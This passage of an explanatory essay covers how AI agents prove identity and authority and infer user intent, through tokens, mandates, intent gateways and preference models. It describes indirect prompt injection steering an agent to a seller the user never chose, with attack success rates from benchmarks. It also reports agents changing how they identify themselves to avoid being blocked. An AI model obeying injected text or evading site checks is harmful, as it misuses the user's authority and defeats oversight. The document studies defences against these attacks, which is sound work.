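All these tokens start from a login, so if the teenager with his father's password authorises an agent, every token will be valid and will name the father. South and colleagues let the link to the person vary in strength, from an email address to a more robust digital identity. A passkey would help against fake login pages. Where a mistake about the person would be serious, the service may want government-issued evidence.

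A 2024 EU regulation provides for such evidence. It requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that holds officially confirmed facts such as a name, an age or a driving licence. The user can show a service only the facts it needs, so she can prove she is over 18 without revealing her date of birth. If the account required a wallet, the teenager would need his father's phone and a way to unlock the wallet as well as the password. But a wallet improves only the link between person and account, so the airline would still need a delegation token to know which agent the father had authorised and for what.

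Many people don't want agents to handle such documents. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* reports a survey by Signicat, an identity company, in which 95% of financial providers planned to support applications started by an authorised agent, but only 15% of 4,050 European consumers would trust AI to use their digital identity.

Better proof of who is behind an agent also means less privacy. Flanagan (2026) raises this problem in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, after an IETF meeting in San Francisco where several groups discussed how to identify agents. She asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what this means for the people they act for. An airline has to know who its passengers are, but a bookshop does not have to know who is browsing. If a traveller's agent shows the same identifier to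 the airline, the bookshop and a pharmacy, the three can combine their records of her.

Kasselman and colleagues advise putting as little personal information in tokens as possible. Where this matters, they prefer a token that looks like a random string, which a service can interpret only by asking the server that issued it. The server can also revoke such a token quickly, but it gets a record of where and when the traveller's agent is active. South and colleagues suggest signed credentials that the traveller can present without contacting a central provider each time. This gives her more privacy, but they admit that developers would have to rebuild functions such as revocation, which existing login systems already handle well.

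Bucci and colleagues offer a partial solution, a chain of responsibility in which nobody needs a globally recognised identity. The airline could know only the company that runs the agent, and that company would know the traveller. In a dispute, the airline would go to the company. This protects the traveller's privacy from the airline, but it works only if the company keeps good records and cooperates.

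### Trusted Agent Delegation

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID identity system, presented Trusted Agent Delegation in November 2026. The proposal tries to match the amount of identification to the risk. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) says the problem is that agents act as intermediaries for millions of people, so the servers they visit can no longer see the individual users.

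Biometric Update retells Cloudflare's example of a personal assistant named Ezra, who runs errands for four clients. A shop and a bank that deal with Ezra have no complaint about her, but when one client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove which of the four ordered it, because it dealt only with her. When the bank notices that one client is guessing passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which shuts out the other three.

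Under the proposal, a website would choose among four levels of identification according to the risk. At the lowest level the user brings no identifier, so the site can judge only the agent. At the "session" level the site can connect the requests from one visit and can stop that visit without affecting the agent's other users. At the "account" level a stable identifier connects a user's visits over time. For high-risk actions, the "unique" level requires an identifier from a third party that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID. A user could build a good reputation with a site under such an identifier, even if she always sends an agent. If a site reports an abusive user, the company that runs the agent must act against that user, so the site does not have to block everyone else.

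Part of this already works for some of Cloudflare's customers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a site can now use a hashed (scrambled) user ID to act against one account behind a shared agent. The rest is still planned, with no dates. Cloudflare wants to take the open problems to the IETF with a new coalition, but Rijo notes that the company has not named the coalition's members.

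Both companies would profit if websites adopted the proposal. Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026) describes how Cloudflare's chief executive is positioning the company as the entry point for agents. Cloudflare's method for agents to sign their requests, Web Bot Auth, already underlies agent payment schemes from Visa and Mastercard. World ID is one of the few credentials that would qualify for the highest level. *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) reports that World had already launched a toolkit in March that lets verified people delegate their identity to agents. So far, most of the evidence for the diagnosis comes from companies that sell a remedy, though this does not make it wrong.

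Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity also disagree with South and colleagues about narrow permissions, which South and colleagues rely on to contain the damage a misled agent can do. The two companies doubt that narrow permissions will be enough, because agents usually ask for broad ones and get them, and consumers may prefer an agent without limits to a restrictive one. They put more trust in knowing which user is behind the agent and in making its operator deal with abuse. That would help protect a bank against password guessing, but it would do less for an honest user whose agent makes a mistake, since she has not abused anything and needs a limit that stops the agent in time.

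Few agents currently prove their identity or authority. Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions* (2026) reports that the security company Arkose Labs found personal agents identify themselves less than 3% of the time. Arkose sells software that detects undeclared agents, so the figure needs independent confirmation. The company's chief executive says agents are changing how they identify themselves to avoid being blocked. An agent has little reason to identify itself to a website that will then block it.

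Some companies are trying to give agents a reason to identify themselves honestly. According to Search Engine Journal's *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways*, Walmart announced in October that it would give each agent a separate profile inside the customer's account. The customer would either set a spending limit or approve every purchase. Until then, her purchases and her agent's had appeared together without distinction. In the same month, Meta and the customer-service company Sierra published a first draft of a Personal Agent Protocol. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) explains that a business using the protocol could verify an agent's identity and then open a session that only that agent can use. On 1 November, the protocol's website did not yet name any business that used it with customers, according to Search Engine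 Journal.

### What a valid token leaves open

The sample token would not have stopped the ticket with the extremely long layover, because it sets no limit on layovers and the traveller had not thought to ask for one. Kasselman and colleagues assume that an agent turns its user's request into a list of permissions it needs before it asks for a token, but their draft does not cover that step. The mismatch arises there, when "the cheapest flight" becomes a route and a maximum price.

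Supporters of provable authority can reply that nobody could trace or correct the mismatch without it. Suppose the traveller complains about the ticket and the airline has only a record of her login. She may have bought the ticket herself and regretted it, someone may have stolen her password, or her agent may have spent more than she allowed. The airline can't tell which happened, and each would need a different remedy. With the tokens and a reliable log, an investigator could rule out most of these explanations and find out whether the travel agent or one of its sub-agents chose the fare. The supplier could then correct the agent, and the traveller could set a limit on layovers for her next trip.

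The reply is convincing about tracing but much less so about remedies. A log can show that the agent stayed within its permissions, but not who should pay for the unwanted ticket. It can also count against the traveller, because it proves she authorised any flight on this route for up to $900. Bank of America already tells customers who share their login with an agent that they are responsible for whatever it does, and a signed delegation would give a company firmer grounds for saying the same.

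Whether the record helps the traveller depends on what it contains. Biometric Update, in its article on the office assistant, recommends that the record of an approval state only what the user saw. For risky actions, it also recommends that approval require something an agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey, because the record is worthless if the agent can press the approve button itself. With such a record, the traveller could at least prove that nobody had shown her the layover.

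## The view that each action must match a declared purpose

An agent with permission to delete mail can delete a folder when its user only wanted it to find a hotel confirmation. Some engineers therefore want software to check whether each action fits the task, as well as whether the agent has permission. The user or her software declares a purpose before the agent starts, and a program outside the agent compares every action with that purpose. If the purpose is to find a hotel confirmation, the program blocks any deletion.

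People already give others access to money on these terms. An employee with a company card for a trip to Sydney is allowed to pay for a hotel there but not for a sofa, even though the card would work for both. The employer doesn't have to issue a new card for each trip. Similarly, an agent could keep a broad permission for months while its purpose changed with each task, which would ease the conflict South saw between flexible agents and least privilege.

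A program that checks each action separately also misses harm that comes from a combination of actions. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives the example of an agent that may read confidential documents and send email to outsiders. It can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. To stop the leak, a program has to keep track of what the agent has already done.

### What a declaration contains

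In Muruaga's design, a gateway stands between the agent and the services it uses. The gateway is ordinary software that blocks any action that fails one of six conditions. These cover the agent's identity, its scope and budget, the link to the current task, approval for high-impact actions, a working audit log and the declared intent. An action that the gateway rejects never reaches the airline, whatever the language model outputs.

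Whoever starts the session declares the intent, and the agent cannot change it later. For the flight, the declaration could contain:

- an objective in words, such as "buy a flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C."
- the permitted resources, here flights on that route and the traveller's inbox
- the permitted types of action, here searching, reading and buying
- prohibitions, such as any change to her saved payment details, which override everything else
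- optionally, a map of which action may touch which resource.

The map matters when a task involves several resources. Suppose the agent has to read the inbox and change an old booking. Without the map, a declaration that permits both actions and both resources would also let the agent change the inbox.

The gateway checks each action's resource and type against the declaration. Muruaga describes no check that uses the objective, so the sentence closest to what the traveller wants has no effect on which actions are allowed. The declaration can also run in "warn" or "audit" mode, in which the gateway records actions that depart from the purpose but allows them.

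### Why a purpose can narrow authority but not widen it

Let S be the agent's scope, with R(S) the resources and A(S) the types of action it allows. Let Ψ be the declared intent, with its own resources R<sub>Ψ</sub> and actions A<sub>Ψ</sub>. Muruaga proves that if

$$R_\Psi \subseteq R(S) \quad \text{and} \quad A_\Psi \subseteq A(S),$$

then for every action a,

$$\mathrm{Admit}_\Psi(a) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Admit}_S(a).$$

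If a declaration of purpose lists only resources and actions that were already in scope, it can reduce an agent's authority but cannot add to it.

Suppose the traveller's agent may search for, buy and cancel flights, hotels and hire cars. She declares that it should search for and buy flights from Melbourne to Washington. The proof applies to any action that the declaration permits, such as buying a ticket on this route. Buying is a declared action and the ticket is a declared resource. All declared actions and resources are within the agent's scope, so the purchase is too.

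An action can be within the scope but outside the declaration. Booking a hotel in Washington is one example, so the gateway refuses it. If someone tried to declare "sell her frequent-flyer points", which was never in scope, the proof's condition would fail and the system would reject the declaration at the start of the session.

The proof covers resources and types of action but not combinations of actions, for which Muruaga's design allows an exception. The scope can prohibit certain pairs of actions, such as reading private files and emailing outsiders. If the declared intent explicitly permits both actions, the gateway lifts the ban on combining them. A traveller who asks her agent to read her passport scan and email it to a hotel would lift the ban for the session, and the agent could then also email the scan to someone else. A declaration cannot lift bans on longer sequences of actions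 in this way.

The result also does not establish whether the smaller set of actions is the right one. For example, the ticket with the extremely long layover is still in the set because it is a flight from Melbourne to Washington.

### Signed mandates, with the user present or absent

A gateway works inside one system, but in a purchase, the shop and the card company also need evidence of what the user wanted. Payment companies are building this evidence into mandates, signed records of what a user authorised an agent to do and within what limits.

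Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, is version 0.2. It has a Checkout Mandate for what the user buys and a Payment Mandate for how she pays. These replaced the first version's Cart Mandate and Intent Mandate, which PayPal describes in its developer guide. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work on standardising AP2 will continue in the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that also develops login standards.

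If the traveller is present when the agent buys, the process works as follows.

1. She asks for a flight, and the agent puts together a booking with the airline.
2. The airline returns a signed checkout with the ticket and its price.
3. The agent drafts the two mandates. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout, so nobody can attach them to a different booking.
4. A "trusted surface" shows her the mandates. This is a screen that ordinary software controls, because AP2 does not allow a language model in this role. She confirms, for example with a face scan, and the software signs with her key.
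5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds her card details, which checks it and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the airline. The airline checks the mandate against its own checkout and takes the payment, and the agent gets signed receipts.

The traveller could catch the bad ticket at step 4 if the screen showed the layover. Whether it does depends on what the airline puts in the checkout, because AP2 does not specify the checkout's contents.

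If she wants the agent to buy later, without her, she signs "open" mandates that contain conditions in place of a finished booking.

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks she wants it to buy and drafts the conditions.
2. She approves them on the trusted surface. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. She leaves. The agent finds a flight and gets a signed checkout from the airline.
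4. The agent completes "closed" mandates for this flight and signs them with its own key.
5. The card company checks the closed Payment Mandate against her payment conditions, and the airline checks the closed Checkout Mandate against her conditions for the booking. If a condition fails, they reject the purchase. If the airline is unsure, it can call her back to approve the booking herself.

The agent may not try an open mandate again until it has received a rejection. Otherwise it could buy two tickets with one mandate.

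Mastercard developed a similar format, Verifiable Intent, with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) announced it in March as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026, draft 0.1) calls the two cases "Immediate" and "Autonomous". The user's card provider first certifies a key on her device, and the certification lasts about a year. She then uses the key to sign either a finished purchase, valid for about 15 minutes, or a set of conditions, valid for 24 hours to 30 days. In the autonomous case, the agent also signs the final purchase, and its signature is valid for about five minutes.

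Mastercard separates conditions that a machine can enforce, such as the amount and the merchant, from descriptions such as brand, colour or size, which only give context. In its example, a user asks for a racket and balls for under $300 from one named shop. Software can reject a purchase for $301, but if the user also described the racket as blue, that alone would not stop the agent from buying a red one.

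### A mandate for the flight

AP2's existing conditions would not have protected the traveller. Its *Checkout Mandate* has two conditions for the purchase, a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable items. Its *Payment Mandate* has eight for the payment, including an amount range and a total budget. One of these sets the dates of the payment, not the journey. None of the conditions in either mandate concerns travel time or refunds.

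Developers may add new types of condition if they specify a format and a checking method for each. The simplified mandate below uses AP2's amount range, in cents, and four invented conditions for flights. In AP2 itself, the payment and checkout conditions would be in two linked documents.

```json
{
  "payment_constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 90000 }
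  ],
  "checkout_constraints": [
    { "type": "flight.route", "from": "Melbourne",
      "to": "Washington, D.C.", "tickets": 1 },
    { "type": "flight.departure",
      "not_before": "2027-01-15", "not_after": "2027-01-17" },
    { "type": "flight.max_travel_time", "hours": 30 },
    { "type": "flight.refundable", "required": true }
  ],
  "agent_key": "key-of-travel-agent-77",
  "exp": 1796169600
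}
```

Suppose the bad ticket cost $640 and was for a 58-hour trip leaving on 16 January. It meets the conditions on price, route and date, but the 30-hour limit rules it out. The refund condition would also rule it out, because the ticket was non-refundable, but on its own that condition would allow a refundable ticket with the same layover.

The traveller would probably not have written the 30-hour limit herself, but a travel company could ask every customer for a maximum travel time after earlier customers complained about long layovers. Standard conditions like this would let her benefit from other customers' experience.

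Matching each action to a declared purpose would not help with a problem that nobody had included in the mandate. Suppose a traveller authorizes an agent to buy a refundable ticket under $900, and it finds one for $870 that takes 27 hours and connects in a country where she needs a transit visa. She has no visa and may not be able to board, but the ticket meets every condition in her mandate. Someone could add a visa condition for the next customer, but each new condition also rules out flights. If no refundable ticket under $900 meets them all, the agent buys nothing.

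The conditions on the journey also depend on the airline's cooperation. Its software has to support `flight.max_travel_time`, and the airline has to check this condition before the sale, because the card company checks only the payment. Events after the signing, such as a strike at the connecting airport, can also cause problems. A draft submitted to the IETF notes that a valid mandate does not show whether outside conditions still hold when the agent acts, and proposes additions to Verifiable Intent to address this.

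### When someone else's text steers the agent

An outsider can also misdirect an AI agent by putting text in something it reads, such as a web page or an email, worded so that the agent takes it as part of its task. Security engineers call this prompt injection. It can make the agent a confused deputy, like the service that overwrote the billing records. The agent then uses the traveller's authority to serve whoever wrote the text, for example by booking through a seller she never chose, even though her login and the agent's token are both valid.

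No current model is completely resistant to indirect prompt injection. Muruaga cites Gray Swan's IPI Arena, a test with 272,000 attacks, in which between 0.5% and 8.5% of attacks succeeded against each of the 13 leading models. *Bounded Agents* therefore assumes that an attack will succeed and limits what the model can do next. The gateway treats all text as data and takes the agent's authority only from the signed record of the session.

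To test this, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate step, without first persuading the agent to take it. The test covered 609 task-attack pairs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and chat tools.

| Type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money to the attacker | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
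| Deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as adding calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The ban on combinations accounts for the result in the first row, and the declared intent is the main reason for the results in the other two. Eighteen attacks still succeeded, and in 14 of them the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user. If the user had asked for a calendar entry, for example, the gateway could not distinguish the attacker's entry from the user's. On another benchmark, 60.4% of the attacks aimed at direct harm succeeded. They needed only one action within the agent's scope, and the gateway does not examine details such as the amount or the recipient. A signed mandate does check some of those details, so using both methods would work better than using either alone.

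These results come from synthetic benchmarks, and Muruaga also designed the attacks meant to exploit knowledge of the system. With the gateway, the completion rate for users' tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated human approval, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval. In the travel tests, though, the completion rate with simulated approval was about the same as without the gateway.

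### The semantic intent gap

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed about 80 sources and identified five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes, the first being "semantic intent verification". They consider the gaps structural and do not expect engineering alone to close them, partly because the same model can respond differently to the same input. A credential that proves what an agent is therefore cannot guarantee how it will behave.

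For the flight, software can check the ticket against the mandate, but it can't check the mandate against the traveller's wish, because that wish is not stored anywhere. Under the AP2 specification, the agent drafts the mandate "after it has determined what task the user wishes it to perform", but how it determines this is outside the specification's scope. One of the protocol's stated principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", yet the agent still has to infer what she wants before she signs. If it leaves out the layover and she doesn't notice, her signature approves a mandate without it.

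The agent's reasoning is equally hard to check. Suppose two agents buy the same ticket under the same mandate, one after comparing forty flights and the other after following text planted by a ticket seller. The gateway and the airline would see identical purchases. Muruaga accepts this limit and excludes from the design "whether a single authorized action is the right one".

The gap already affects who will get their money back. American Express plans to protect cardholders from charges caused by agent errors if a registered agent has sent it the customer's authenticated intent. Under Intent Intelligence, the framework it published for this in October 2026, the card issuer would receive the customer's approved instructions before the agent buys anything (The Paypers, *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*). However, ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should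 prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the company may not accept claims where the intent is "subjective or non-verifiable", such as "best" or "really nice". The framework had no live integrations when it was published.

Under such terms the traveller would probably lose her claim however she worded her request. "The cheapest flight" is verifiable, but the agent bought that, so it made no error. "A decent flight" would have been closer to what she wanted, but the company might have refused the claim as subjective. The protection works best for wishes that a person can express in numbers or names.

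### Limits that work without knowing the wish

Supporters of declared purposes can accept all of this and still defend the limits. A price cap of $900 holds even if nobody knows why the traveller is going to Washington. Whatever the agent misunderstands, it cannot spend the rest of her credit on this mandate. Similarly, the refund condition lets her get her money back if she discovers the transit visa problem before the flight, even though nobody foresaw it. Muruaga's budgets include a ceiling on irreversible effects, which also applies whatever the agent was trying to do.

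The limits can also hold when agents delegate to other agents. Muruaga proves that the damage an agent can do cannot grow as authority passes down the chain, provided that each agent's scope stays within the previous agent's and that money already spent counts against its budget. For repeated purchases, EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has drafted shared "Intent Services" that would let shops and card companies look up what a customer authorised, including cumulative budgets.

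There is good evidence that this defence works against attackers, at least in simulations. The evidence that it prevents honest misunderstandings is weaker, because the benchmarks counted only completed tasks and successful attacks, and no real users judged whether they had got what they wanted.

A limit must also leave the agent some choice, or there is no point in having an agent. Dozens of flights might cost less than $900 and take less than 30 hours, and the agent can't tell from the mandate which one the traveller would have picked. She could add conditions until only one flight was left, but then she would have chosen it herself.

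## The view that the agent should work out what the person wants

Some researchers and AI companies think the agent should work out which of the permitted flights the traveller would want from her words, her reason for the trip and her past choices. They also want the agent to treat its answer as a guess.

Supporters of this view start from the fact that nobody can list in advance every condition a mandate might need. AI developers have the same difficulty with the rules for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, warns that rules often fail to anticipate every situation and can lead to poor results when followed rigidly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the company's rules for its models, including those in ChatGPT, to a written constitution, which cannot provide for every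 case and needs interpretation.

Permissions don't remove the need for guesswork, because the agent may have to infer the user's wishes just to draft a mandate. If so, it should base that inference on good evidence.

The agent should also keep track of how unsure it is about what the person wants. If it estimated a 20% chance that the traveller would hate the layover, it would have a reason to tell her before buying a non-refundable ticket, whereas an agent that was certain she cared only about price would have no reason to mention it.

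### How developers tell their models to read a request

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to look beyond the literal wording of a request. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to respect the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and to consider the context and, where available, the user's history as well as the wording.

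Anthropic and OpenAI both let their models consider the goal behind a request but restrict how the models may act on it. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

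The wish to avoid a very long layover is among what Anthropic calls "background desiderata", standards that a user might not mention even if asked about their goals. Anthropic's example is a programmer who expects Claude to keep using the same programming language. When users leave such standards unstated, OpenAI's models should generally assume that their goals and preferences resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being", which also spares them trivial questions. An average person would dislike a very long layover, so this default would have helped the traveller.

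The two texts treat autonomy similarly. Under Anthropic's text, Claude may object to the way a user wants a bug fixed, but should then try to fix it her way. OpenAI compares its model to a conscientious employee who can politely push back and respects the user's final decision. Anthropic puts more weight on the user's long-term well-being. If she mentions that her boss will fire her unless the code works, Claude might consider whether to address her stress, without being paternalistic. OpenAI lets its models assume a weak preference for things like kindness and the pursuit of truth, but this assumption must not override her instructions.

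The texts differ most on the limits of a task. In September 2025, after releasing an agent for ChatGPT, OpenAI added rules on the "scope of autonomy". The model and the user must share an understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop and ask. The model may not exceed this scope even if that seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI wants the scope recorded in a semi-structured form, with fields such as the maximum cost, so that software can enforce it. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope.

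In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip from San Francisco to London, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the model to book everything. The model first replies with a short list of what it plans to do, which assumes a budget of $4,000 and a preference for non-stop flights, neither of which the user had mentioned. It then asks whether to go ahead, so the user can correct its inferences before it spends any money.

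Anthropic relies more on judgement. It tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation, not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It expects to give more detailed guidance for agents later. Judgement can handle cases that no rule covers, but Anthropic admits that it is less predictable and harder to evaluate than rules. For a purchase, OpenAI's written scope has the advantage that the user can check the ticket against the list afterwards.

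OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes described in its *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenagers and questions based on false premises, and none concern the rules on intent or autonomy. Both companies admit that their models do not always follow the texts. The texts are therefore evidence of what the developers want, but only tests can show what an agent does with a real request.

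### Assistance games

A default such as "an average, reasonable human being" does not reflect how one traveller differs from the average. An agent can learn this by studying her choices. The usual starting point for this research is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and co-authors described in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

The game has two players, a person and a robot, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the person wants, which only she knows. The robot starts with several hypotheses about her wishes and a probability for each. It updates the probabilities as it watches her, and it acts on what it believes so far. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to keep learning what she wants. Asking her a question is worthwhile if the answer might change what the robot does.

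The person also has a reason to teach the agent. If the traveller knows that it is learning from her bookings, she may be better off picking a flight that makes her taste obvious, even if another flight would suit her slightly better this time.

In the game, the person already knows what she wants. But if people construct many of their preferences while choosing, as Slovic found, there may be no fixed reward for the robot to discover.

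### One booking, worked through

The following example is illustrative, with invented numbers. The traveller once paid $1,100 for a 22-hour trip when she could have paid $900 for one of 38 hours. The agent considers two hypotheses about her:

- A: only the price matters to her.
- B: an hour of her time is worth $30 to her.

Before looking at the booking, it gives each a probability of 0.5.

The agent then needs a rule for how likely she was to choose the fast trip under each hypothesis. It can use the formula for choices that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out, which for two options becomes the logistic rule

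$$P(\text{fast}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-0.01\,D)}$$

Here D is how much better the fast trip was for her, in dollars. The factor of 0.01 per dollar is β, which measures how reliably she picks the better option.

If only price matters, the fast trip was $200 worse, so D is −200. If an hour is worth $30, the 16 hours she saved were worth $480, which is $280 more than the extra fare, so D is 280.

| Hypothesis | D | Probability of choosing the fast trip | Belief before | Belief after |
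|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: only price matters | −200 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| B: an hour is worth $30 | 280 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which weights each hypothesis by how well it predicted the choice:

$$P(B \mid \text{fast}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.94}{0.5 \times 0.94 + 0.5 \times 0.12} \approx 0.89$$

One booking has moved the agent from no opinion to a fairly strong one, but this result depends on the factor of 0.01. If her choices were much less consistent and the factor were 0.001, the same booking would raise its belief in B only to 0.56.

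Suppose the agent now finds two flights that meet her mandate. One costs $700 and takes 29 hours, and the other costs $860 and takes 22 hours. If an hour is worth $30 to her, the faster flight saves $210 worth of time for an extra $160, so it is $50 better. If only price matters to her, it is $160 worse. The agent weights these two cases by its beliefs, finds that the faster flight is better by a little over $25 on average, and buys it.

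The agent never considered that an hour might be worth $15 to her. Her old booking fits that value too, since it only suggests that she valued an hour at more than $12.50, the $200 she paid divided by the 16 hours she saved. If the agent starts again with three equally likely hypotheses and takes the booking into account, it assigns a probability of 0.57 to $30 an hour, 0.36 to $15 an hour and 0.07 to her caring only about price. The cheaper flight is then better by about $3.

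The traveller's wishes and history are the same in both calculations, but the agent buys a different ticket because a designer added one hypothesis. An agent that remains uncertain can at least detect that the second calculation is nearly a tie, which is a good reason to show her both flights.

### How developers build a profile or a digital twin

A profile covers much more than the single number the calculation tracked, and a language model can use it to predict a person's answers to questions she has never been asked. Researchers call such a model a digital twin. The profile may be a short list of facts such as age and income, a written portrait, or the full transcript of an interview. Many commercial agents build their profiles from earlier conversations, which they store in memory.

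Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, recruited 12 people in the UK and built a twin with each of them. Each twin was an agent meant to represent that person, and could answer questions about home energy, such as when to charge an electric car.

1. Each participant filled in a survey about their values, personality, attitudes, household and home. It used established questionnaires where possible, including a 21-item scale of values.
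2. Microsoft 365 Copilot, running the model GPT-5, turned the answers into a description with a few sentences on each topic, addressed to the participant as "you". Fell checked it against the survey.
3. The model used the description to predict how the participant would answer some energy questions, for example how easily they could use less electricity between 4 and 7 pm. The participant had already answered these and could compare the two sets of answers.
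4. In an online interview scheduled for an hour, the participant corrected the description and tried out the agent.
5. Later, the participant and the agent separately answered questions about five new scenarios, which gave an independent check.

The third and fourth steps set this method apart from many others. In some projects, researchers build a model from the transcript of a long interview, but Fell points out that the people interviewed can't then review or update the model's description of them. Some corrections in his study were small but personal. One participant objected to being described as "in mid-life", and Fell then edited similar wording in other descriptions.

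He also distinguishes two ways to judge such an agent. An agent that acts for a person succeeds if she feels well served, while an agent that stands in for her succeeds if its answers match what she would have said. A personal shopping agent has to do both, and it can succeed at one while failing at the other. The traveller might be delighted with a flight she would never have picked, or unhappy with the one she would have picked.

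### What the design must settle

If the company that runs the agent holds the traveller's profile, she may lose years of learned preferences when she switches companies. If every shop keeps its own profile of her, each sees only part of her life and has an interest in selling her its goods. She could keep the profile on her own device, but an agent that runs on a company's servers would still have to receive some of it. One compromise is for her device to answer narrow questions, such as whether she would accept a 29-hour trip, as a digital wallet does about her age. A company that asked enough of these questions could still reconstruct most of the profile.

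OpenAI lets its models use a user's history to interpret her requests, but its rules for models do not determine what the product stores or for how long. The company explains that these rules, the Model Spec, describe the model and not the whole product, which includes features such as memory.

The traveller must also be able to read the profile. That is easy if it consists of sentences, as in Fell's study, and much harder if the system has adjusted a model's internal numbers to fit her. She can correct a line such as "You will pay about $30 to save an hour", but the system must then decide what to do if her bookings contradict her correction. The woman who wants to shop less might delete "likes buying clothes on Friday nights" and write "is trying to stop". Her purchases would support the original line, but Frankfurt's account of second-order desires gives the agent a reason to follow the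 correction.

Deleting a line may also have little effect. If the agent removes the line about $30 but keeps the old booking, it will draw the same conclusion before the next trip. A user who wants the agent to forget something therefore needs a way to delete the evidence too, or to forbid the inference.

Profiles also go out of date. The traveller may have paid for the fast trip when she had a better salary. A simple remedy is to date each piece of evidence and give old evidence less weight. In the calculation, the booking favoured B over A by odds of about 8 to 1. If the agent gives the booking half the usual weight, by taking the square root of the odds, its belief in B is 0.74 instead of 0.89. How quickly evidence should lose weight depends on the subject, because a taste for window seats may last for decades while a budget can change in a week. Fell argues that keeping an agent in line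 with a person takes continuing work, and that the benefits last only if the person keeps checking and updating the agent.

The agent also needs to treat a person's work and private roles separately. Suppose the traveller's employer paid for the fast trip. If only her own spending matters to her, she had no reason to prefer either flight, so the probability of her choosing the fast one was 0.5. If an hour is worth $30 to her, the probability was 0.99. The booking then raises the agent's belief in B only to 0.66. An agent that didn't know who had paid would overestimate the probability of B and might spend her own money too freely on her next holiday.

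Separate profiles for work and private life would prevent this mistake and stop an employer's agent from learning about her debts or health. But she may need a wheelchair on both work and private trips, so she should be able to share individual facts between the profiles.

### When the guess is a stereotype

An agent that knows little about someone has to rely on assumptions about people in general. OpenAI's "average, reasonable human being" makes this assumption explicit, but someone still has to decide what is average. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's constitution, calling it "aggressively 'WEIRD'" (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) because it treats the independent individual as the basic unit of moral concern. An agent with that assumption might take a woman's request to "find something that suits us" as a question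 about her own tastes, when an older relative decides how her family travels.

More information about a person doesn't always solve the problem. Fell's agents had a survey and an interview to draw on, but their answers were more decisive than those of the 12 people and much more alike. An agent whose answers drift towards those of other agents replaces some of what is particular about its user. The sample was too small for statistical conclusions, and the study covered one subject and one model. A larger literature examines how accurate twins are in general.

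Defenders of inference reply that an assumption about people in general is only a starting point, which a person's own choices soon correct. The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose a designer believes most people will pay for speed and starts the agent with a belief of 0.95 in B. A thrifty traveller then chooses the 38-hour trip for $900. The agent's belief in B falls to 0.55, so it still rates her as more likely than not to pay for speed. After a second such choice, the belief falls to 0.07.

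Two choices are few, but she has to make them herself. Once the agent does the booking, she stops producing evidence that could correct the agent's guesses. It buys her a fast flight, she takes it because she has no other ticket, and the record shows another fast flight. A careful designer would not count the agent's purchases as her choices, and would have the agent offer her a real choice from time to time. People with unusual tastes would benefit most, since the starting assumption fits them worst.

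The other common reply is to let people correct their own profiles. Most of Fell's participants recognised themselves in their agents, and some felt that the agent put their preferences better than they could. But the independent check found that people's answers only partly matched their agents' answers. Fell therefore warns that taking part can become an "overtrust engine", which increases people's trust while hiding the mismatch. Home energy may be an especially hard case, because few people have settled views on it and it is difficult to tell whether an agent is representing a preference or helping to create one. Travel is more familiar, so the traveller might catch more mistakes, but her approval of a profile is still weak evidence that an agent using it will choose well for her.

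### When the guess serves the provider

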